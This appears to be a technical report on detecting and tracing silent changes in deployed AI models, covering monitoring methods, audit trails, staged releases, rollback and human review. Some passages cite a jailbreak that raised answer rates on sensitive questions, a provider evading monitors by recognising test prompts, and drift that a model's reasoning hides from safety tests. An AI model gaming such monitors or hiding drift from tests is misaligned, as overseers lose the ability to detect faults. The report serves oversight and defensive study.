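An entry based on news coverage can record that a chatbot gave dangerous advice on a certain day. Unless the company disclosed it, the entry can't include which version was running, when that version was trained or what started the training. There is usually no way to tell whether a fault arrived with the latest update or had been there since launch. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a review of more than 750 cases, concludes that some uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable and that certain patterns of incident are structurally ambiguous. Retraining loops add another ambiguity, because if a model gets a little worse over 30 updates, an editor could reasonably count one incident or 30.

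The quiet failures are scarce in these collections too. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) assembled 36 verifiable public incidents and classed 19 as silent. Only four of the 36 involved model drift, far too few to estimate anything from, and two of those were silent. The researchers chose cases with documented harm, and acknowledge that minor incidents seldom reach court documents or regulators' files.

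Even a complete list of failures wouldn't give a failure rate, because nobody publishes the total number of updates. Ten bad updates among 1,000 would be much more worrying than ten among a million. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* discusses the same gap in medicine, where most electronic health records don't mark which decisions AI influenced. With better logging, hospitals could calculate a rate of bad outcomes for those decisions, but they would still need to compare it with the rate for similar decisions made without AI before they could attribute the outcomes to the AI.

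Basic data on retraining loops is missing: how many versions a company put into service, how many it rolled back, and why. Xin and colleagues could count deployments because Google's software logged every run automatically, and other operators with similar software could do the same.

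## Measurements of silent change and the records needed to trace it

Companies rarely publish how often they change a deployed model, but outsiders can detect some changes by sending the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers. *ChatLog* (2023), an early attempt, recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some daily and some monthly. Such measurements can show that a service has changed, but only the operator has the records needed to determine whether a retraining loop caused the change and which data were responsible.

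### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's code ran and passed the tests without editing on 52% of coding problems in March, but only 10% in June.

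The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which kept the testing site from running it. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March, so GPT-4 had not become worse at programming.

The prime-number result is also weaker than it looks. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, points out that all 500 numbers tested were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly everything composite. They concluded that neither version could do the task. Chen and colleagues later added composites to their test, and the March version still scored 84%. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. The critics used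 only products of two primes with no small factors. More than half of the composites in Chen and colleagues' range are even, and the March version recognised those easily.

The critique distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour, which fine-tuning can change without changing the capability. A lower score therefore does not necessarily mean lost ability, but for refusals and honesty, the behaviour is what matters. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a well-known jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8% without the jailbreak, a difference of six questions that chance could explain.

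Chen and colleagues measured chance variation in one of their tests, an opinion survey, by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of the model's opinions changed between versions. Without repeat runs, nobody can tell how much of a difference between versions is normal variation.

### Cheap tests for any change at all

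Repeating whole benchmarks costs too much for most outsiders. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these numbers.

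The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in changing batches. The test therefore compares averages from two periods. It then mixes the numbers from both periods and splits them at random many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap that large. In trials on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring of one model would cost about $0.14 a year.

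Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They counted only large, abrupt shifts, so they may have missed small ones. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and two other providers they asked didn't reply.

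Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) needed only the text of the reply. They looked for prompts to which a model has two equally likely first tokens. Even at the setting that normally makes a model choose its most likely token, its answer to such a prompt varies between the two. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

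The method sends five such prompts three times each. When two tokens are evenly tied, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times in a quarter of cases, so one prompt is weak evidence of a change. This would happen by chance on all five prompts in only about one in a thousand checks. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the team found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which shows that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

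Neither method can distinguish a new model from new server software, or a dangerous change from a harmless one. They are best used to decide when to run a fuller test of behaviour. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and answer them consistently, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

### One name, different behaviour

A fuller test takes much more work. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ChatGPT encourages delusional thinking. Another AI model played a user in 14 scenarios, such as mania or belief in a conspiracy, and research assistants graded each of ChatGPT's 20 replies. When the team repeated the test of ChatGPT-5 two months later, using the same model name in the API (the interface for programmers), the behaviour reversed. The name had no date, so OpenAI could change the model without changing the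 name.

Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as in the chat interface. An outsider who monitors only the API may therefore miss a change that most users experience, or report one that they don't. The two human graders agreed only moderately, so small differences are unreliable, but grading noise is unlikely to explain a complete reversal.

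Even a dated version name does not guarantee that a model's behaviour will stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o, under a fixed version name, to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback. The effect under study appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of the eight in June. The paper infers that OpenAI had silently updated the model.

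That is possible, but other things can cause such a difference. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) repeated a published experiment and linked a shift in the results to a bundle of six test settings, which it varied within a single day under one model name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model under one fixed name reasoned before answering in 59% of trials in June but in every trial when the test was later set up again. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single summary score could have hidden the change. The paper advises researchers to record the date of each test and keep some reference questions to check whether the service still behaves as before.

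### Faults in serving an unchanged model

A service can also get worse when nobody has retrained anything. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. All three lay in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how traffic was spread across servers raised the share from 29 August, and it reached 16% in the worst hour.
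- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.
- New code for choosing tokens exposed an old compiler bug that could discard the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed it.

Anthropic corrected the routing fault on 4 September, a month after it began, and finished the last rollouts on 18 September. Its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic had used spot checks and small staged releases, but relied too heavily on noisy tests. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

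Sampling also made the routing error hard to find. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the exchange usually went there too, so in early August an affected user saw the fault repeatedly, while an engineer testing in a single session would most likely have seen no fault. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

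Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software developer who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A unit test might have caught the compiler bug but probably not the routing error, so both kinds of test would help.

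A retraining loop could make the effects of a serving fault last longer. Users who receive garbled answers give them a thumbs-down, and training on those ratings would then discourage the answers the model would have given without the fault. Operators can prevent this by logging which server and settings produced each answer and dropping the affected conversations before the next run.

Changes to the product around a model can have similar effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes, none of which altered a model's weights. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The instruction had passed weeks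 of internal testing, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. To trace a change in behaviour, an operator therefore needs a history of the whole system, including its prompts, reasoning settings and servers.

### How small losses get past every check

Suppose a chatbot correctly refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and an approval check lets each new version score up to half a point below its predecessor. Twenty updates in a row can each lose half a point and pass, leaving the chatbot refusing 88% of them. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, that would take about four days.

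Comparing every candidate with the same approved version catches this gradual loss. If the operator allows a total loss of two points from that fixed baseline, the fifth update fails, because the loss has reached 2.5 points. The operator can also compare each candidate with its predecessor to find sudden faults, but should replace the baseline only when a person has accepted the new level of behaviour. Otherwise the baseline will drift along with the model.

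These figures assume that the tests measure the refusal rate exactly. In practice, the operator estimates it from a sample of prompts. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after an update, the number of prompts needed for each version is about

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor of 2.8 comes from the chosen significance level and power. At 5% significance, a difference must reach 1.96 standard errors to count as a change, and an unchanged model sets off a false alarm in one test out of 20. Catching a real fall of the chosen size 80% of the time, known as 80% power, adds another 0.84 standard errors.

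| Fall in correct refusals | Prompts needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 98% to 97.5% | about 13,800 |
| 98% to 96% | about 1,140 |
| 98% to 88% | about 100 |

With 1,140 prompts, the operator would expect about 23 wrong answers before the fall to 96% and about 46 after it. The same test would detect a half-point fall only about one time in eight. A second benefit of the fixed baseline is therefore that a loss too small to detect reliably at each step becomes easy to measure once it has built up.

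An operator who considers a missed fall worse than a false alarm can choose 90% power, which takes about 1,500 prompts. At 5% significance, a loop that updates nightly would have about 18 false alarms a year, half of them for apparent improvements. Retesting on fresh prompts removes most false alarms, since a chance result seldom recurs.

Many safety tests are far too small to detect silent changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculated that his set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only falls of at least 11 to 23 percentage points. Rewording a question adds less information than it seems to, because answers to the rewordings tend to agree, so Kaplan counted 180 prompts based on 30 questions as 30 independent items. Asking both versions of a model the same questions can make the comparison more precise.

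Most of the noise in the tests came from the models' own randomness, not from the AI that scored the answers, so adding questions would have helped more than improving the scorer. Scores for an unmodified model also varied by up to about three points between servers, so an operator should rerun the baseline alongside each candidate on the same equipment instead of relying on a score from months earlier.

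### Drift that reasoning hides

A test with enough prompts can still miss a change if it uses the wrong settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. He then asked the model questions unrelated to medicine, such as whether it would accept more access or resources than its task needed. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct medical advice.

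| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons before answering | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

A model trained on 75% harmful advice looked the same as the harmless copy when reasoning was on, but its share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower with reasoning off. An operator who tested with reasoning on and later turned it off to save money could expose users to months of accumulated drift in one day, with no update to explain the change. Shortening the reasoning instead might be safer, since a few hundred tokens were enough to hide most of the drift.

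Kaplan also measured the model's internal activity, which changed steadily with the harmful share even when the answers did not. Operators can take these measurements because they have the weights, but outsiders usually can't. He tested two small models and caused the drift on purpose, so the size of the effect in commercial systems is unknown. Testing with reasoning on and off is still worthwhile because it takes little effort.

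### What an audit trail must hold

Tests can show that behaviour changed. To find out which data caused the change, an investigator needs records of every version, including those that never reached users. The table lists the records an investigator needs, some of which laws may also require.

| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Data snapshot | Find the examples and labels that were new in the faulty version, and which model's conversations they came from |
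| Code | Check whether the training or labelling software changed |
| Settings | Check how long training ran and how it mixed data sources |
| Random seeds | Repeat the same shuffling and sampling |
| Parent version | Follow an inherited fault back to its origin |
| Trigger | See why the run started, and whether a false alarm caused it |
| Reward definition | Work out which behaviour training favoured, and how strongly |
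| Test results | Date the change and see what the tests left out |
| Approver | Ask the person who accepted the version, or examine the rule that did |
| Serving configuration | Rule out a fault like Anthropic's |

The records also need precise words. Afdideh and colleagues note that "fine-tuning" can mean changing all of a model's weights, changing some of its layers, or training a small add-on. Their taxonomy gives operators standard terms for what changed, why, with what data and for how long.

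Suppose a chatbot starts to accept false medical claims, and nobody notices until it has gone through 60 versions. If the fault arrived in one update and stayed, engineers can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. After about six tests, they can identify the update that introduced the fault, such as the one from version 41 to version 42.

Next they compare the two versions' records. If the code, settings and reward are the same, they pick out a suspicious batch from the data that version 42 added. They then retrain from version 41 several times with the batch and several times without it, using different random seeds. If the fault appears only in runs with the batch, they have good evidence that the batch caused it. They should keep the rest of the data in both sets of runs because, as Clarke and colleagues showed, some poisoned examples have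 an effect only when mixed with ordinary ones.

No single batch causes a fault that grows over 60 updates, so engineers would look for something that all the updates shared, such as the reward or the labelling rule. This search is impossible if the loop stores only its latest data and settings.

### What defeats an audit trail

Users may ask a company to erase their data, or the company may have promised to delete logs after a month. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of training material on AI systems that process personal data, advises recording what was deleted, when, and who authorised it. This record shows an investigator that the snapshot is incomplete, but can't restore the missing examples. The chapter also warns that a model may have memorised personal information, in which case its archived weights must be protected like the raw data and eventually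 deleted. An operator might therefore have to delete the old version it uses as a baseline. Choosing a baseline from before the loop began to learn from users would reduce this risk.

If an AI model labels the training data, changes in that model can also affect the next version of the system being trained. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that AI judges changed some verdicts when they were run again under the same version name. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.16% of its verdicts and Sonnet 4.6 changed 3.57%. Replacing one version with the other reordered about five of 45 pairs in a ranking of models. An operator who keeps only the judge's name and the original conversations can't be sure of recreating the labels, so the audit trail has to include the labels.

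Training often cannot be repeated exactly either. A recorded seed fixes the random choices in the software, but chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and these small differences can grow during training. This may not matter much for a large effect. When Kaplan repeated some of his fine-tuning runs with new seeds, the results agreed within their margins of error. A rare failure is harder to trace because several repeat runs may miss it by chance.

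When a loop learns from live use, its data contains users' reactions to the version in service at the time. Engineers can retrain on those saved reactions, but they can't find out how users would have reacted to a different version. They can therefore trace the effect of a batch of data more easily than the effect of an earlier decision that shaped the batch.

A business that fine-tunes or builds on another company's model also can't record the parent version if the provider changes the model without changing its product name. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related one the next. The paper suggests that a silent change in infrastructure may be the cause. Model outputs also vary at random, so one failure is weak evidence of such a change, and only the provider's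 records could confirm it or rule it out.

### Proving which model gave an answer

Digital signatures can protect some of these records. The operator signs the fingerprint of the weights file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The operator can sign data snapshots and test results the same way. These signatures make it harder for an intruder, or an agent with access to the training system, to alter the records unnoticed.

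A valid signature doesn't show that the data were clean or that the model is safe. An automatic loop that holds the key will sign poisoned versions as well as good ones, so someone outside the loop should hold the key that authorises promotion. A signature on the weights also doesn't cover how a server runs them. Such signatures would probably have stayed valid throughout Anthropic's faults.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe two tools meant to prove that a particular answer came from a particular model. zkLLM produces a mathematical proof for each answer, but each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chatbot. TOPLOC needs considerably less computing because it uses compact fingerprints of the model's computation. Both tools require the provider's cooperation. Until providers routinely offer such proofs, a customer who wants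 to know whether a model has changed must rely on what the provider says and on repeated tests.

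## Tests of approval checks, staged release and rollback

Approval checks, staged release and rollback are meant to limit the harm from bad updates, but they also delay or reject good ones. Sadeghian and colleagues measured both effects by combining the three safeguards in one automatic policy and running it on 13 datasets. They expected it to beat simpler policies almost everywhere, but it did not.

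### When broken data looks like a changed world

Suppose a mail filter uses the number of links in a message to detect spam, and a software fault starts recording zero links for every message. The filter misses more spam, and its rising error rate sets off the drift alarm. A change in spammers' tactics can have the same effect, so an error-rate alarm may not distinguish corrupted data from drift. A filter retrained on the faulty counts learns to ignore links, and will do worse than the old one once engineers repair the counter.

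Sadeghian and colleagues therefore had their policy check the inputs as well, which works immediately because it needs no labels. The check flags a numerical field if its average or variance moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level, if too many values are missing, or if the field gets stuck on one value. It also measures how much the field changes from one record to the next, because a fault that fills the field with random values from its normal range barely changes the average or variance. The policy keeps flagged records out of the drift detector because they would keep causing false alarms, even after a rollback.

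The check caught 99.9% of the records in which the researchers had replaced every field with random values. It caught only 0.5% of those in which they had changed the units of some values and deleted a few others, a fault they had designed to evade it. The staged release was meant to deal with such faults.

### How the policy chooses a response

The policy retrains only if three conditions hold together:

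- A drift detector has raised an alarm.
- Labels have arrived for at least 70% of the records in the planned training window.
- The model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points since before the change.

If the alarm goes off but either of the other conditions fails, the policy alerts an operator and keeps the current model.

A retrained model goes through a two-stage release. It receives 20% of the traffic until 300 of its predictions have labels, then all the traffic until another 600 have them. During both stages, the old model scores the same records in the background. The policy rolls back to the old model if the new model's accuracy is more than three points below the old one's, if the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer, if the inputs look corrupt, or if the labels stop arriving.

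A model that survives both stages must still show that it is better. The policy looks only at the records where exactly one of the two models was right. If the new model won on a of them and the old one on b, promotion requires

z = (a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ 1.

The new model takes over with 55 wins to 45, where z is exactly 1, but not with 54 to 46, where z is 0.8. This test is lenient because a candidate no better than the old model would pass about one time in six. The second stage also exposes every user to a version that nobody has yet accepted. That may be tolerable for a spam filter, but a chatbot's operator would do better to keep the share of users small until the safety tests are finished.

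After a rollback, the policy blocks retraining for a while. If corrupt inputs caused the rollback, it enters a hard hold, which ends once 200 records in a row look clean or 5,000 records have passed. If the new model simply performed badly, it enters a soft hold of up to 1,500 records. During a soft hold, the policy may retrain early if accuracy drops much further, labels are available and the inputs are clean.

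Sadeghian and colleagues used two kinds of hold because a single fixed wait long enough to outlast a data fault could leave the system unable to respond to real drift soon afterwards. Their planned test found no benefit because an unrelated rollback upset the timing, so they built a new stream in which real drift began 500 records after the corruption ended. The single wait blocked retraining through the start of the drift in all 30 runs. The two-hold version could respond in all 30 and finished with an accuracy of 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the single wait. Neither version could have responded at the start of the drift if it had begun 200 records earlier, so the test shows that the design can help but not how often it would.

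### What the safeguards were worth

The experiment scored each policy by its utility:

U = correct predictions − CᵣNᵣ − CₐNₐ − C_bN_b.

Nᵣ, Nₐ and N_b are the numbers of retrainings, alerts and rollbacks, and each C is the penalty for one of them, measured in wrong predictions. The penalty for an alert was 5% of the penalty for a retraining, and the penalty for a rollback was 20%. If the penalty for a retraining is 100 wrong predictions, a policy that gets 9,000 predictions right, retrains five times, raises 20 alerts and rolls back twice scores 9,000 − 500 − 100 − 40 = 8,360.

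Eight of the 13 streams were public datasets in time order, on subjects such as electricity prices, flight delays and insects. The researchers made the other five by adding drift or corruption to some of these. Labels arrived 800 records late. The six baseline policies were:

- never retrain
- retrain on a schedule
- retrain at every drift alarm and deploy immediately
- raise alerts but never retrain
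- retrain at every alarm, with the two-stage release as the only safeguard
- retrain at an alarm only if the expected gain exceeds the cost.

When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, scheduled or alarm-triggered retraining had or tied for the best score on every stream. As the penalty for retraining rose, the full policy did better. On four streams it beat both scheduled and alarm-triggered retraining, as well as no retraining, but only within a limited range of penalties.

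| Stream | Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with corruption and then drift added | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with gradual drift added | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity, with abrupt drift added | 237 to 961 |

Below each range, the penalty for retraining is too small to justify the safeguards, and above it the best policy is never to retrain. The four streams come from only two original datasets, so they provide weaker support than four independent successes would. The full policy also did less well against the cost-aware baseline, which beat it on 10 of the 13 streams when each retraining was counted as equal to ten or fewer wrong predictions. The full policy led on five streams when each retraining was counted as equal to 100.

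The safeguards also take time, with a full cycle of waiting for labels, training and testing lasting about 6,400 records. The full policy did better than alarm-triggered retraining on an insect stream whose changes were at least 25,497 records apart, but mostly did worse where change was continuous or came faster than the cycle. Its clearest benefit was that, on the five streams with added changes, it retrained before the change only an eighth to a third as often as the alarm-triggered policy.

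The flight-delay stream with subtle corruption was meant to show the value of rollback. In 22 of 30 runs, the policy rolled back after the corruption began. But when the penalty for retraining was low, it finished about 25,800 points behind alarm-triggered retraining, a gap equal to nearly 5% of the number of records in the stream, and it scored lower in every run.

Sadeghian and colleagues give two reasons for the policy's poorer results. The policy starts training before all the labels have arrived, so its models learned from fewer examples, and the decision tree they used coped badly with a field that held thousands of flight numbers. The policy also lost with a simpler learner, though by less. The design of the stream may also have favoured the alternatives, because the corruption lasted until the end and a model fitted to garbled inputs was never tested on clean ones afterwards. In a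 real service, engineers would eventually repair the fault, and that model would then be fitted to the wrong kind of input.

When the penalty for retraining was low, removing the staged release from the full policy raised utility on 11 of the 13 streams. This also removed rollback, because the policy can only roll back during a release. On the forest-cover data, the policy then retrained 99 times per run instead of about 60, and the extra updates raised utility. The staged release had been rejecting many models that would have improved the service.

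This result does not show that staged releases fail to stop bad models. The researchers planned to test this by scoring each new model against the one it would replace on the same 5,000 records, but they abandoned the comparison because some models appeared too close to the end of a stream.

The staged release may have misjudged candidates because a few hundred records from one moment may not resemble the next 10,000, however precisely the policy measures them. Spreading the test traffic more evenly made its accuracy estimates 2.3 times as precise but brought no clear gain on the electricity data. An operator also can't simply copy the best settings, because sending the new model 10% of traffic instead of 20% gained 12,384 points on one corrupted stream and lost 2,945 on another.

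### Why equal errors are a poor measure of safety

Counting every error equally is reasonable for a model that predicts flight delays, but a chatbot's errors can differ greatly in harm. Suppose an update gets 1,000 more ordinary answers right per million requests but gives dangerous instructions to ten more people. The formula scores this as a gain of 990. The update scores worse than the current model only if the operator counts each dangerous answer as more than 100 ordinary mistakes. The researchers' software allows errors to be weighted differently, although their experiments weighted them equally. Someone has to choose the weights before seeing a candidate model's results, because it is easy to find a reason to favour a model that has just scored well.

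Giving some failures more weight also doesn't help if nobody observes them. The two-stage release uses about 900 labelled predictions to evaluate a candidate, which is too few to reliably reveal a failure that occurs once in 10,000 predictions. Honesty and refusals therefore need targeted tests, and a candidate that exceeds the failure limits on these tests should be rejected even if it is more accurate elsewhere.

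*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with a limit of this kind. The system labels a small random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds 20%, it hands some cases to people and then rolls back or retrains when it can. The paper reports safety violations separately from operating cost, so a low cost can't offset violations in a combined score. On a set of medical images from several hospitals, the system had no violations at a cost of 24.6, in units where one retraining costs 12. Scheduled retraining had nine violations at a cost of 41.5, and alarms that led to no action had 46 at a cost of 3.2.

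However, the 20% limit applies to average error, and the method becomes impractical for very rare failures. If n randomly chosen answers contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that fewer than one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, an operator would have to check about 30,000 answers, find no dangerous ones, and repeat this for every update.

### Waiting for approval and handing cases to people

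Human approval delays promotion, but the delay may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Dasari increased the time needed to train and deploy a model from 11 steps to 520, in streams of 10,000 steps, the accuracy of scheduled retraining fell by less than one point after an abrupt or gradual change, and by about five points when old patterns kept returning.

For retraining triggered by an error threshold, the delay raised accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7% after an abrupt change, because it stopped the system from using up its allotted retrainings on false alarms. An operator who adds a review step should still check that it fits the retraining schedule. With a delay of 520 steps and a run due every 500, the system skipped every other run.

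Valli V and Ji tested a learned policy that updated the model in 1.6% of time windows, compared with 9.9% for a fixed schedule. The learned policy had a higher F1 score (0.21 against 0.17) but lower balanced accuracy (50.6% against 50.9%), a measure that gives delayed and punctual flights equal weight. It saved computing time but did not clearly improve the predictions, since each policy scored higher on one measure.

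An operator can also respond to drift by letting the model decide fewer cases alone. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) studies a model that answers alone when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. The operator promises 95% accuracy on the cases that the model decides alone. After a change, the system can retrain the model or raise the threshold. For each response, the table shows the percentage of 500-case windows after the change in which accuracy on those cases fell below 95%.

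| Response | New topics appeared | Some labels swapped meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 94 | 96 |
| Retrain when audits show a fall in accuracy | 86 | 93 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 83 | 62 |
| Reset the threshold in every window | 37 | 21 |

Resetting the threshold worked best, but people then had to handle 302 of every 1,000 cases with the new topics and 572 with the swapped labels, compared with 110 and 133 for the loop guided by audits. The audit-guided loop reacted slowly, partly because it relied on about 25 audited cases per window, but it never retrained when nothing had changed. Brom had predicted that this loop would do better than the alternatives, and treats the comparison with threshold-setting as exploratory.

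Changing the threshold doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't weaken a refusal or teach the model to flatter. It is therefore a good temporary response while engineers find out what has changed. It can't replace their decision, because even the best response failed to meet the guarantee in more than a third of the windows after new topics appeared. It also requires reviewers who have spare time and can recognise a wrong answer.

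### Reviewers who see mostly harmless changes

The closest evidence on how people would review frequent model updates comes from reviews of AI agents' work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had proposed. Between the earliest and latest tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

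Over roughly the same months, reviewers approved a smaller share of code written by people, so they had not simply become more lenient about everything. The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work was sensible. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out. They lean towards habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments.

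In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers miss real faults in a controlled experiment. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes inserted a defect. Participants readily spotted the defect when it made a test fail, but when the tests passed anyway, they often missed it and remained confident. Many ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and some found evidence of it but misread it. A reviewer is in the same position when a candidate model has good scores but a subtle honesty fault.

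Experts miss faults too. In *EduPanel (2026)*, a test of AI judges for teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers planted in the AI's ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. If reviewers did equally well on 1,000 model updates, 20 of them harmful, they would stop about nine harmful updates and object to 98 harmless ones. More than 90% of their objections would be mistaken, which would give managers a reason to overrule them.

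Sending reviewers fewer updates might help. Suppose automated tests select 100 suspicious updates, including 16 of the 20 harmful ones. At the same rates as before, reviewers would stop seven of the 16 and object to about eight harmless updates, so nearly half of their objections would be right. To stop as many harmful updates as before, they would have to catch 55% of those they saw, which is plausible if the lighter load keeps them alert.

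*Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* uses a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires to reach a similar conclusion, that sending every agent action for approval can be less safe than sending only some. The paper did not test this on people. However, when people labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not for the paper, they agreed only moderately, so a company would need to write down what counts as a dangerous change before asking several people to look for one.

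*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files in actual use, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had gone through automatically, because some users turn off approval requests rather than answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A page of test scores can be just as unhelpful to someone deciding whether a chatbot has become less honest.

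Better presentation may not be enough to make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight (2026)*, a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, adding deliberate friction, monitoring for careless approvals and removing incentives to approve by default. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, and a second review of work that one person has approved in a long unbroken run. These ideas are sensible, but neither paper shows that they help people catch more faults.

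There is better support for making silent faults visible. Instead of average scores, an operator could show the reviewer every test request that the approved baseline refused and the candidate answered, along with both replies. To check honesty, the operator could also show the questions on which the candidate now agrees with a user's false claim. Operators could occasionally submit a candidate with a known fault and count how often reviewers stop it. If reviewers catch fewer than half, the operator shouldn't rely on their approval as its main protection.

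### What a rollback cannot undo

Rolling back is quicker, but it may restore a model with its own faults, as OpenAI's 24-hour rollback of GPT-4o did. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that an automatic rollback in medicine or lending can silently bring back the deficiencies that led to the retraining, and they recommend involving a person in such cases.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents (2026)* describes two further problems in the work of AI agents, which also apply to retraining. A system can keep a faulty state and reuse it later, and restoring an earlier state does not reverse effects outside the system. Restoring a model's weights can therefore leave a good deal of damage in place:

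- The logs still contain the bad version's answers and users' reactions to them. If the loop trains on these logs, the next version can learn the same fault.
- Saved memories may contain false facts or bad instructions, which the restored model will read.
- Another team may have used the bad version to label data, or trained a smaller model on its answers. Those systems keep the fault until someone finds and corrects them.
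- A customer may already have missed a bank's fraud warning, or a patient may have followed false medical advice.

### Which data to hold back before training resumes

Suppose the mail filter's link counter breaks on 3 March. A version trained on the faulty counts enters service on 5 March. The operator rolls it back on 9 March, and engineers repair the counter on 10 March. Users can report a message for up to 14 days after it arrives.

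It would be natural to discard the data from 5 to 9 March, when the bad version was in service. But the faulty counts from 3 and 4 March, which caused the problem, would then go straight into the next training run. The operator has to trace both the broken inputs and everything the bad version influenced:

| Hold back | Reason |
|---|---|
| All mail from 3 to 10 March | The link counts are wrong whichever version sorted the message |
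| Reports on mail sorted from 5 to 9 March, including those that arrive up to 23 March | The bad version determined which mistakes users saw |
| Labels that the bad version produced for other models | They repeat its errors |
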